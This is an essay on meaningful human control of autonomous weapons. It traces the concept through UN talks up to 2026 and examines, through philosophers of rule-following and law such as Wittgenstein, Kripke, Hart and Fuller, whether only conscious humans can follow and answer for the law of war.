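# Meaningful human control and the conscious, rule-following, responsible agent

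## What meaningful human control asks for, and the human it takes for granted

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people control an automated system in a way that goes beyond being present and keeps them responsible for what the system does. Campaigners coined the phrase for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated it at the United Nations since 2014, and it now also appears in discussions of self-driving cars, medical software and automated decisions in public offices.

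Much of the debate is about how predictable the machine is, how far it can roam, and whether anyone can switch it off. But meaningful human control also presupposes a person who decides consciously, knows which rules apply, acts on them, and can answer afterwards for having kept or broken them. This is the agency assumption. People who call for meaningful human control tend to take it for granted, though every part of it is open to dispute.

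In a hypothetical case, software combines drone video with intercepted phone signals, marks a building as a weapons store and proposes it as a target. An officer's screen shows the location, a confidence score and an estimate of the number of civilians nearby. She has the authority to refuse the strike. She approves it, and an aircraft destroys the building.

Her decision must pass two main tests under international humanitarian law, the law of war. Distinction requires her to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm she can expect is excessive compared with the military advantage she anticipates. Distinction here is mostly a factual question of whether the building is a weapons store. Proportionality is harder because she must weigh lives against military gain, and there is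 no agreed scale for doing so. Both tests depend on what an attacker had reason to believe beforehand, so the death toll alone does not settle whether she broke the law.

The officer's software is not strictly an autonomous weapon system, because a human has to act between the choice of target and the strike. This makes the case more useful, because the officer is present, has some information and is free to say no, yet it is still an open question whether she is in control.

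### Where the phrase came from and why it spread

The phrase first appeared in April 2013, in a paper on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give this history and set out the organisation's original requirements. An operator and the others who plan an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

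A year later the phrase was a major theme at the first UN expert meeting on such weapons. It spread partly because people feared what writers now call a responsibility gap, where a weapon picks the wrong target and no human is answerable for the choice. Horowitz and Scharre point to the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

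Its vagueness also helped. Many who wanted a ban believed that autonomous weapons would never meet the standard, while a government that wanted the weapons could say that it intended to stay in control. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worried that the phrase would become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Article 36 never insisted on the adjective and also accepted "significant", "appropriate" or "necessary". Campaigners remain flexible about the wording. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that by their nature rule out such control, accepted "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as another name for it, and added that how the control is characterised matters more than the term used.

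The loose wording conceals a disagreement about what the requirement is for. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools. On one view, human control is a design principle that helps people use weapons in compliance with existing law. On the other, which they call maximalist, it is a separate legal principle on a par with distinction and proportionality, so a weapon that met every existing rule would still be illegal if no human controlled it in the right way. The agency assumption matters far more on the maximalist view, because if control is only a means to compliance, a better means, human or not, could in principle replace it.

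None of Article 36's three requirements is specific to weapons, and the idea soon spread to other kinds of automation. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an account of meaningful human control that they meant to cover self-driving cars as well. They argue that a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and be traceable to a human who understands the system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a related requirement, which it calls "human oversight", that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and to disregard or override an output. The military officer's role then falls to a loan officer or a doctor, who must follow anti-discrimination law or professional standards instead of the law of war.

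### Where the UN talks stand

The diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

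The report defines the weapons by their capabilities. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", resulting in loss of life.

As it stood in December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control". By the end of the talks, delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment", so "human" qualified only the judgment. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because, according to its delegate in a United Nations transcript, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey put a narrower reading on record a few hours before the adoption. Its delegate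 understood the references to control and human judgment not to create a legal standard beyond existing law or require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

On the last day of drafting, the United States and Russia also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. The officer carries out this kind of review when she looks at her screen and decides. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an article on the same investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists other deleted provisions: that systems should work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and that users should take ethical considerations into account. Human Rights Watch still judged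 the report from the talks a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, though it failed to reflect all the progress made (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

Those negotiations did not follow. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, ended in the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports from Geneva that a clear majority early in the week backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by half past three in the morning the text had become a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A reference to prohibitions and restrictions had also been removed.

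The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft that instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss presidency of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and renewed its call for binding rules.

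The two sides disagree about whether to make new law and how directly a human must be involved in each strike. In the positions reported from Geneva, neither side suggests that anyone other than humans and their states should be held responsible for the use of these weapons. Even Turkey, which opposes a binding instrument, described acceptable autonomy as functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand.

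### What the human has to do

Horowitz and Scharre arrived at their own definition by comparing the proposals of campaigners with the way armed forces already use weapons. It has three components:

1. Human operators make "informed, conscious decisions" about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
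3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

In a thought experiment that explains the first component, someone sits in a room and must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires every shot, but the control is far from meaningful because that person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. At the other extreme is a fighter who kills an enemy soldier with a sword. The officer at her screen is somewhere in between. If she approves whatever the software marks, she is close to the person with the light bulb. If she combines what the screen shows with what she knows of the weapon, the area and the software's weaknesses, and judges whether this strike is lawful, Horowitz and Scharre would count her as in control. It would not matter to them that machines supplied much of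 her information. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers.

Horowitz and Scharre require less of the human than some campaigners do. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that works for limits on military robots, proposed that a commander needs full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that no one who used a catapult had full awareness of where the stone would land, and that no one can recall a thrown rock. They argue that a definition that rules out most of the history of warfare cannot identify what is new about autonomy.

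Horowitz and Scharre's reply is a good one, but it creates a problem for their own first component, because they never define "conscious" and their examples stretch the word a long way. Soldiers who storm a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. By their count, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles without a human pressing a button for each one. Humans set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, and watch in case it has to be switched off. Horowitz and Scharre say that people make informed, conscious decisions in all these cases. That may be so, but the conscious decision in missile defence may come hours before the shot, and the soldiers hardly have time to deliberate. Their definition leaves open how aware the human must be, and at what moment.

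They are more definite about why a human must be in control. Machines are not moral agents, they write; the law of war binds humans, and it is "humans who adhere to it or break it". Someone who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon has used a tool and is responsible for the crime. They also report the view that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgment that people should make, even if a machine could do it lawfully. These claims are about what kind of being can be bound by a rule, and they go well beyond the need for good information and a reliable off switch.

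### Which tasks need a conscious agent

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), the international law scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the tasks that human control has to perform. They derive three roles for the human from the law of war, the law on responsibility, and the principle of human dignity.

As a fail-safe, the human prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or into excessive harm. This check must be reliable and must not fail for the same reasons as the thing it checks, but it does not have to be done by a conscious agent. The officer may be good at it, since she can notice washing on the balcony of a supposed weapons store. But if a second program noticed such things more often, there would be no reason to prefer her as a fail-safe.

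The human is also someone who can be held legally responsible when an attack breaks the law. Whether this role requires consciousness depends on the kind of responsibility. A war crimes conviction requires mens rea, a mental element such as intent or knowledge, which only someone with a mind can have. It is less clear whether that person must also have been conscious of the relevant facts when acting. But a state can owe compensation for an unlawful strike, and states are not generally thought to be conscious.

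The third role is moral agent. On this argument, respect for human dignity requires that decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property come from someone who can appreciate what they mean. The people in the building have a claim to this even if they are combatants, and even if a machine would make the same decision. Of the three roles, this one relies most openly on a conscious human. It is also the only one that would go completely unfilled if a perfectly reliable machine replaced the human and the state behind it always paid its debts.

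### The assumption as an argument

Set out in steps, the agency assumption runs as follows:

1. Rules on the use of force address agents who can grasp the rules and act on them.
2. Grasping a rule and acting on it takes consciousness.
3. Only such an agent can be held responsible for complying or failing to comply.
4. Machines are not such agents.
5. So force stays under rules only if such a human controls it.

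Most of the steps have backers in the Geneva talks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in a report that ThePrint carried that some states see accountability gaps because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. That is close to premise 1. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed draft language under which no one can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, and added that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only under meaningful human control. Those statements rest on premises 3 and 4. Diplomats hardly ever voice premise 2, although the word "conscious" in Horowitz and Scharre's first component suggests it.

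Each premise could be false for a different reason. Premise 1 is false if a rule of war can fully serve its purpose without an addressee who understands it, for instance as a constraint that engineers build into a weapon. Premise 2 is false if someone can take a rule as a standard and act on it without being aware of doing so, as a practised driver seems to do at a red light. Premise 3 is false if it can be right to hold responsible a person who never thought of the rule, or a body that has no consciousness at all, such as a state or a company. Premise 4 is false if some machine is conscious in the relevant way, or if premise 2 is wrong and a machine can grasp rules without being conscious.

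The conclusion also depends on the assumption that force is under rules only when it is controlled by someone who can follow rules and answer for them. The four premises cover who can do these things, but they don't establish that assumption. A critic could accept all four and reply that force is under rules whenever it conforms to them, whoever or whatever brings that about. A defender has to explain what would be missing if force conformed to rules without such a person in control.

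The conclusion also does not specify when the human must exercise control. A commander who tests a weapon, limits it to a stretch of open sea and switches it on is a conscious human with some control over what follows, and so is an officer who approves targets one at a time. The argument alone does not show that the officer's kind of control is better. It requires that at least one of these people understood the rules and acted on them. What it means to understand a rule and act on it is a much older question in philosophy than any about weapons.

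## What it is to follow a rule

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. Anyone could write its behaviour down as a rule, but nobody thinks the thermostat knows the rule. A dog that has learned to wait at the kerb is a harder case. It waits because waiting brought it food and pulling ahead did not, and its owner can say it got something wrong when it fails to wait. But the dog doesn't know there is a rule about kerbs, and it would have learned to run into the road just as readily if that had brought it food.

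Suppose a soldier has an enemy medic in his sights and does not fire. The law of war prohibits attacking medical personnel. The soldier's rifle may have jammed, or he may be holding back only because his sergeant is watching. Or he may know that soldiers must not attack medics and take that as settling what to do. In all three cases he conforms to the rule, which means that he behaves as it requires, for whatever reason or none. He follows the rule only if he behaves that way because he understands it and takes it as a standard for his conduct.

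In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Kevin Schieman, of the US military academy at West Point, draws the same line using the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account of rule-following. On this account, someone who follows a rule accepts it and acts in conformity with it, and the acceptance explains the action and makes it rational. Schieman notes that as he types he conforms to infinitely many possible rules, including one that requires people to wear shoes at the computer. He isn't following that rule, because it has nothing to do with why he is wearing shoes. He adds that the difference matters in criminal law, where intent is generally relevant as well as conduct.

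According to Premise 1 of the agency assumption, rules on the use of force are addressed to agents who can grasp the rules and act on them. This claim about rule-following is only as clear as the idea of grasping a rule, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard to explain.

### The pupil and the sceptic

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, §§185–242). A teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers, and the pupil does well up to 1,000. The teacher then asks him to carry on adding 2 beyond 1,000, and he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says that he went on in the same way as before. Pointing to the earlier numbers doesn't help, because they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". Further explanation may not help either, since the pupil can take that in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein states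 the result as a paradox in §201: a rule could not determine what to do, because "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule".

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper challenge in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the book around which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) organises the whole debate. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes like this:

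x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions.

The sceptic accepts that her memory and her arithmetic are sound. She may know everything about her past thoughts and behaviour, and the challenge is to find something there that makes it true that she meant plus. She never gave herself an instruction about 68 and 57. She may have learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" just as he reinterpreted "plus". Kripke also rejects the idea that meaning plus is a special inner experience, since no feeling contains the answer to every sum. This matters for the agency assumption because, if Kripke is right, grasping a rule cannot consist in a conscious feeling of having grasped it.

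Kripke calls the sceptic's proposal wild, and no one believes it. But if nothing rules it out as an account of what the woman meant by "plus" in the past, nothing determines what she means by it today, and the same would be true of every other word and rule.

### Two readings of proportionality

We can put the officer from the hypothetical strike in the same position. Suppose she has judged 200 proposed attacks, approving some and refusing others, and her legal adviser has agreed every time. All of the attacks would have killed fewer than 30 civilians. Tonight the software proposes a strike on a small store of rifles and estimates 40 civilian deaths. On the ordinary reading of proportionality, she should refuse. Her 200 decisions fit that reading, but they also fit a rival one, on which she should weigh civilian harm against military advantage when the estimate is below 30 and can ignore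 the harm when it is 30 or more.

No lawyer would defend the rival reading, but it is easy to find a more reasonable pair. One reading counts the civilians whom the blast is likely to kill. The other also counts those who will foreseeably die later, for instance because the strike cuts off their water. With invented figures, the officer's record might look like this:

| Target | Expected deaths from the blast | Expected deaths from loss of water | Military advantage | Verdict if only the blast counts | Verdict if later deaths count too |
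|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command post (past) | 2 | 0 | High | Approve | Approve |
| One fighter in a market (past) | 25 | 0 | Low | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ammunition truck (past) | 1 | 0 | Moderate | Approve | Approve |
| Weapons store beside a pumping station (next) | 2 | 60 | Moderate | Approve | Refuse |

Neither reading is unreasonable, and lawyers argue about how far such later effects count. The officer's instructors may never have mentioned these effects. She may not be able to say which reading she has been applying, because the choice between them made no difference until tonight.

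The pumping station example is partly an ordinary legal problem, which states could settle with a clearer text. A clearer text would not settle Kripke's problem, since the sceptic would ask what fixes the meaning of the new words. But the example shows that two people can have the same rule, the same training and a perfect record of agreement, and still disagree about the next case.

### What could make one reading right

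Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to the community. He concedes that no fact about the woman alone makes it true that she means plus. People say that she does when her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. The practice is useful because anyone who wants to buy five apples needs a grocer who counts the way other people do. The officer's community consists of other officers, military lawyers and courts, and they would soon correct her if she approved 40 deaths for a few rifles. They would be less help with the pumping station, because they disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a more general objection to Boghossian and others. The advice to say that people mean plus when they agree with the community is itself a rule, and the sceptic can ask what fixes its meaning.

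Other philosophers say the woman means plus because she is disposed to give the sum when asked, even for numbers she has not yet met. But nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to take in during a lifetime. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, though it will never get there. Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add large enough numbers.

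Mistakes cause more trouble for the view that a person's dispositions fix what he means. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. Most people would say that he is adding badly, but on this view he is correctly computing some other function. Likewise, an officer who underrates civilian harm at the end of every night shift would be correctly following a laxer rule of her own. Jared Warren's remedy is to count only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are rested, sober and clear-headed. The encyclopedia's objection is that a clear head may guarantee that someone gives the sum, but the sum is the right answer only if she meant plus, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Kripke also objected that a disposition is a fact about what someone will do, while a rule is about what she should do.

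The same difficulty affects machines. Kripke considered whether a machine built to add could settle the matter. He noted that machines break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to do. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, found a similar puzzle in artificial neural networks, which learn from examples. When a network classifies a new case in an unexpected way, its designer may say that it has failed to generalise. One could equally say that the network has been using a different classification all along, and that this case is the first to reveal the difference. A program trained on the officer's 200 decisions would raise the same puzzle at the pumping station.

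David Lewis thought that we mean plus rather than quus because plus is the more natural function, whereas quus needs an extra "or" in its definition. Critics reply that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. Naturalness would not help the officer much, since either way of counting deaths could seem the more natural one.

A third group, which includes John McDowell and Alexander Miller, denies that a rule needs an interpretation before anyone can apply it. If it did, the interpretation would need another interpretation, and so on, and nobody would ever act. Wittgenstein concluded in §201 that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it. Miller argues that training in a practice enables a person to apply the rule without any further inference. Kripke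 had called this kind of answer desperate because it leaves the state of understanding mysterious. Crispin Wright concludes instead that nothing really guides us in the most basic cases.

Hannah Ginsborg has tried to find a middle way. On her account, people who mean something by a word are disposed to use it in certain ways and also take those uses to be appropriate, without first having to consult a standard that makes them so. The dog at the kerb is disposed to wait, but it probably does not take waiting to be appropriate.

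None of these answers has won general agreement. Miller's seems the closest to how people learn and apply rules, though it explains less than one would like. The sceptic's challenge does not support premise 1, because it applies to humans and machines alike and so cannot show that only humans follow rules. The officer does have an advantage over a program that has learned from the same 200 cases. She shares a language and an upbringing with the people who taught her, and has much the same sense of which cases are alike, so they have good reason to expect her to apply the rule as they would. The difference is in the evidence, and better evidence about machines could narrow it.

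### Patterns, habits and standards

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who wrote on the same problem from the late 1940s, noticed that a child cannot learn a first language by learning to obey its rules, because the child would already need a language to understand them. Sellars therefore separated pattern-governed from rule-obeying behaviour. Behaviour is pattern-governed when evolution or training has favoured a pattern that the creature does not intend to produce. Examples include the honeybee's dance and a small child's first correct uses of "red". Someone who obeys a rule has the rule in mind and intends to do what it requires. Children begin with pattern-governed behaviour. Once they can think and talk about rules, they can obey them, correct themselves and teach others.

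Sellars connected this with two kinds of "ought", one for what a person ought to do and one for how a thing ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour, but only someone like a clockmaker can act on that rule. Similarly, a weapon ought not to hit ambulances, so engineers and commanders ought to act to prevent this. A rule can therefore govern how a weapon behaves without addressing the weapon, provided it addresses someone.

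The soldier who spares the medic may have been drilled to lower his rifle at the sight of a red cross before he has time to think, and he may also regard the rule as binding. A central question for the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in *The Concept of Law* (1961) was what it takes to regard a rule as binding. He began by distinguishing a group's habits from its rules. A platoon that always eats at six has only a habit if nobody reproaches a soldier who eats at seven. It has a rule about medics if its members spare them, criticise anyone who shoots one and regard the criticism as deserved. People can also share a habit without noticing it, but a social rule exists only where members of the group treat the behaviour as a common standard.

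Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. It requires, in his words, a "standing disposition" to treat a pattern of conduct as a guide for oneself and as a standard for criticising oneself and others. Against common misunderstandings, Shapiro (2006) explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that it is more than an insider's perspective, but requires neither moral approval of the rule nor a feeling of compulsion. A judge, for example, can take it for the sake of a salary.

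The soldier who holds his fire only because his sergeant is watching does not take the internal point of view. He resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only to avoid its penalties. Yet the law of war surely applies to this soldier, and he understands it well enough to stay out of trouble. Premise 1 is true of him only if "act on" includes acting out of fear of punishment. Hart thought a legal system could survive with many such people, as long as its officials accepted the rules. If that holds for the law of war, someone has to accept its rules, but that could be a commander, a legal adviser or a judge rather than the officer at the screen.

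The law is also worded less personally than premise 1 suggests. The basic rule of distinction, Article 48 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions), places the duty on "the Parties to the conflict", as quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Those parties are mostly states, which can understand a rule only through the people who act for them. Article 57, on precautions, comes closer to addressing the officer, because it refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

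### Fuller's responsible agent

The closest precursor of the agency assumption is a claim by Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist and Hart's opponent in a long debate. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller tells of a king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Fuller draws eight principles from these failures and calls them the internal morality of law. Laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They should not apply to past acts, and officials should act in line with them. Hart replied that these were only principles of efficiency, and that one could draw up similar principles for poisoning.

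Fuller defended the principles partly by arguing that they imply a view of human beings. Anyone who sets out to govern human conduct by rules, he argued, must regard people as at least potentially responsible agents, who are "capable of understanding and following rules" and "answerable" when they break them. Judging people by secret or retrospective laws, or ordering them to do the impossible, shows indifference to that capacity. If people lacked it, such treatment would not be an affront, and "judge" would be the wrong word for it, since "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him."

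Engineers can rewrite a weapon's target list overnight without wronging the weapon, and if it then hits the wrong building, they repair or scrap it. In Fuller's terms, they act upon it. By contrast, the officer would have a serious complaint if a court convicted her under a rule that her government had issued in secret after the strike.

Fuller also describes what the law would lose if it gave up this picture of people. In passages reprinted in the Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*, he says that two standards, fault and intent, run through the whole of the law, including contracts and property. Neither applies when a river changes course, taking twenty acres from one owner and adding twenty-five to another's land. Nobody intended the change or is to blame for it, so the usual standards can't be used to decide what justice requires.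 Fuller thought every legal problem would be like that without the idea of a responsible agent. People who fear a responsibility gap have much the same worry about autonomous weapons. They fear that if one destroyed a home, the question of fault would no more arise than it does after a flood.

Fuller's sentence contains most of premise 1 and, in the word "answerable", part of premise 3. It does not mention consciousness, and he was not writing about machines, so premises 2 and 4 need other support. His argument also concerns what lawmakers assume when they make rules, and they can be mistaken. An army may treat its officers as responsible agents while giving them work that leaves no room for responsible action. Fuller's principles give grounds for criticising this, because an order to verify every target demands the impossible if verifying one takes ten minutes and the officer has twenty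 seconds.

### Why the law of war is hard to follow

Schieman's essay is about how much a responsible agent has to understand. He was answering the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that autonomous weapons might keep to the law of war more reliably than soldiers, because machines do not get angry or frightened. Arkin asked only that the weapons do better than human soldiers. Schieman sympathises with this aim but thinks Arkin and others underestimate what it takes to follow the law.

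One difficulty is that the law contains very different kinds of rule. Rules range from instructions for a simple computer, such as "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right", to principles such as "treat people with respect". Anyone who understands the instruction knows how to apply it, whereas the principle applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Most laws fall in between. They may require, forbid or merely permit an action, as the rules of chess permit castling, and they draw their authority from different sources. People usually sense these differences without being able to spell them out, just as a child knows that a parent's order is not like a rule in a game. A programmer who wanted to write the law into a weapon would have to spell them out.

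The meaning of legal terms also shifts. Article 57 requires the parties to take "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air to avoid civilian losses. How strict this rule is depends almost entirely on the standard for "reasonable". Schieman cites research in which ordinary people's use of the word depended on social norms, which vary between communities. He has the same problem when he tells his son not to hit people, because he intends exceptions for self-defence but cannot state them all.

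The law is also hard to follow because its rules depend on one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". A US Army manual of 1956 interprets this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which few readers would guess from the text. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross. According to Schieman, rules of engagement in counter-insurgency operations have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier deciding whether to fire on one has to reconcile the treaty, its purpose and a local order.

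Schieman then considers the objection that commanders may need only machines that conform to the law, whether or not the machines follow it. He has some sympathy for this, and whether such a machine would do as well as a person who acts for the right reasons is a separate moral question. He replies that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would learn at best something very like the ban on targeting civilians, and nobody could be sure that it had learned the ban itself. The worry is sound, but it is Kripke's problem again, and it arises for anyone who learns from examples, including the officer.

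Schieman's other reply was about the technology of the time. He wrote that neural networks did well with cases that resembled their training data but struggled to go beyond it, and he quoted a colleague's verdict that machines "aren't even stupid". He allowed that larger models might develop new abilities, perhaps sooner than anyone expected. Although the essay belongs to the spring 2022 issue of the journal *Existenz*, it discusses ChatGPT and was first published in February 2024.

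The leading models of late 2026 can explain Article 57, apply it to a hypothetical strike, compare it with other articles and revise their conclusion when a user points out a mistake. They also carry out long tasks from written instructions and have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so the claim that they can only fill in gaps between familiar cases is no longer plausible. They still make mistakes, and sometimes break an instruction that they can repeat word for word. Answering written legal questions well also doesn't show that they can judge a strike from poor sensor data.

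Schieman thought that a machine would need an explicit representation of the law to extend it to new cases. Current models can have the full text available while they work, but that does not guarantee that they follow it correctly, just as Wittgenstein's pupil had the instruction and still wrote 1,004. A better test would be how a model handles cases like the pumping station, whether it sticks to one reading, and whether correction changes what it does as well as what it writes. Its explanations are weaker evidence, because the reasons a model gives do not always match what produced its answer. It remains open whether any model accepts the law as a standard, but premise 4, which says that machines are not agents of the relevant kind, can no longer rest on the claim that machines cannot handle abstract rules.

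### Experts who do not consult the rules

Premise 1 may also set too high a standard for humans. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher best known for criticizing early artificial intelligence, argues that people depend on rules mainly while they are learning. He describes five stages. A novice driver changes to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. Competent drivers face more details than they can handle, so they choose a plan and worry about whether it is right. Proficient drivers see at once that they are taking a wet curve too fast, but still have to decide whether to brake. Experts simply slow down, generally "without any awareness". Dreyfus adds that very strong chess players can move every five to ten seconds with little loss of quality, which he thinks leaves hardly any time for analysis.

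If experienced soldiers are like this, they learned the rule about medics in training but no longer consult it. They just see the red cross and lower the rifle. Premise 1 would then describe recruits better than veterans, which would be awkward because armies prefer to give difficult decisions to veterans.

McDowell's answer was that absorbed experts still know what they are doing. A chess master who moves in seconds can explain the move afterwards. The baseball player Chuck Knoblauch's throwing broke down when, in Dreyfus's view, he began to think about it. But even on his good days, Knoblauch had known that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book on the McDowell-Dreyfus debate, finds that McDowell does too little to show that experts generally have this knowledge. The doubt is fair,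 because people can invent a reason after the event and sincerely believe it.

Hart's account offers a better reply, because it does not depend on what the expert is thinking at the time. As Shapiro explains it, accepting a rule means being disposed to guide and criticise conduct by it. A veteran who lowers his rifle without thinking follows the rule if he would cite it if asked why, would regard firing as a failure, and would change his conduct if he learned that he had misunderstood the rule. The last condition guards against invented reasons, because it concerns what he does as well as what he says. The sceptic could still ask which rule the veteran's disposition commits him to. But Hart was asking whether people treat a pattern as a standard, and the disposition is enough for that.

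Dreyfus's account may not fit the officer. On his view, expertise develops as good results strengthen some responses and bad results weaken others. A driver finds out within seconds whether the car has held the curve. But an officer who approves strikes from a screen may never learn who was in the building, so she could do the job for years without becoming the kind of expert who can safely stop consulting the rules. Even an expert should deliberate about proportionality, at least when there is time.

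Premise 1 therefore survives Dreyfus's objection if acting on a rule includes being ready to justify and correct one's actions by it. But this makes it harder to defend premise 2, the claim that grasping a rule and acting on it requires consciousness. A standing readiness is not a conscious episode, and people keep it even while asleep. The international lawyer Gregor Noll holds that the law of war can bind only conscious humans, and that view needs a further argument.

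## The argument that law can bind only conscious humans

Gregor Noll, who taught international law at Lund University in Sweden, makes an argument that would support premise 2, the claim that grasping a rule and acting on it takes consciousness. In *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, Noll (2014) asked whether the operators of weapons that draw on brain science, or their commanders, can apply the law of war. He concluded that they can do so only with a system of human review so thorough that it would remove the speed that armies want from such weapons.

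The question came to Noll after a stay in hospital in 2012. A fellow patient with Parkinson's disease, Leif, had electrodes implanted in his brain. When a nurse switched them on, Leif could suddenly walk unaided, but his speech became hard to follow. Soon afterwards, Noll read in a newspaper that military researchers were interested in using related technology to connect soldiers' brains to weapons.

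### A weapon that fires before its operator knows

Noll compares three ways of combining people and weapons. In the first, a soldier fighting in a city with a computer-aided weapon sees someone who may be a threat, and she must work out whether the person is an enemy, an ally or a civilian before she decides what to do. In the second, sensors on a military jet detect the ultraviolet light of an approaching missile, and a computer releases decoys without any human decision. In the third, a drone operator wears electrodes on her head while she looks at images of enemy territory. When her brain reacts to a target, a computer detects the signal and opens fire.

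The brain can detect and classify a target in about 200 milliseconds, before the person is aware of seeing it. In 2014 Noll believed this was much faster than a computer could do it. An army that used this early brain signal would act sooner than an enemy that waited for its soldiers to notice the target and give a command. It would also process more images. By 2011 the US Air Force had to process 1,500 hours of video a day and had too few people to watch it.

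Noll defines a neuroweapon as a weapon system that uses the operator's brain activity and eliminates consciousness before the attack. No army had one at the time, but some of the parts existed. The Pentagon's research agency had proposed binoculars that would respond to threats the wearer had noticed only subconsciously. With funding from the same agency, Stoica and colleagues had combined brain signals from several people and got better results than with one person's signals.

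Lund University's *Neuroweapons place in a future war*, an interview with Noll, describes a prototype system for use in a tank. Cameras photograph the surroundings, and a computer shows a soldier the pictures too quickly for conscious analysis. If the soldier's brain reacts to a picture, the computer shows it again so that the soldier can judge it consciously. Because of this second showing, the prototype is not yet a neuroweapon by Noll's definition. An army could turn it into one by leaving out the second showing to save time.

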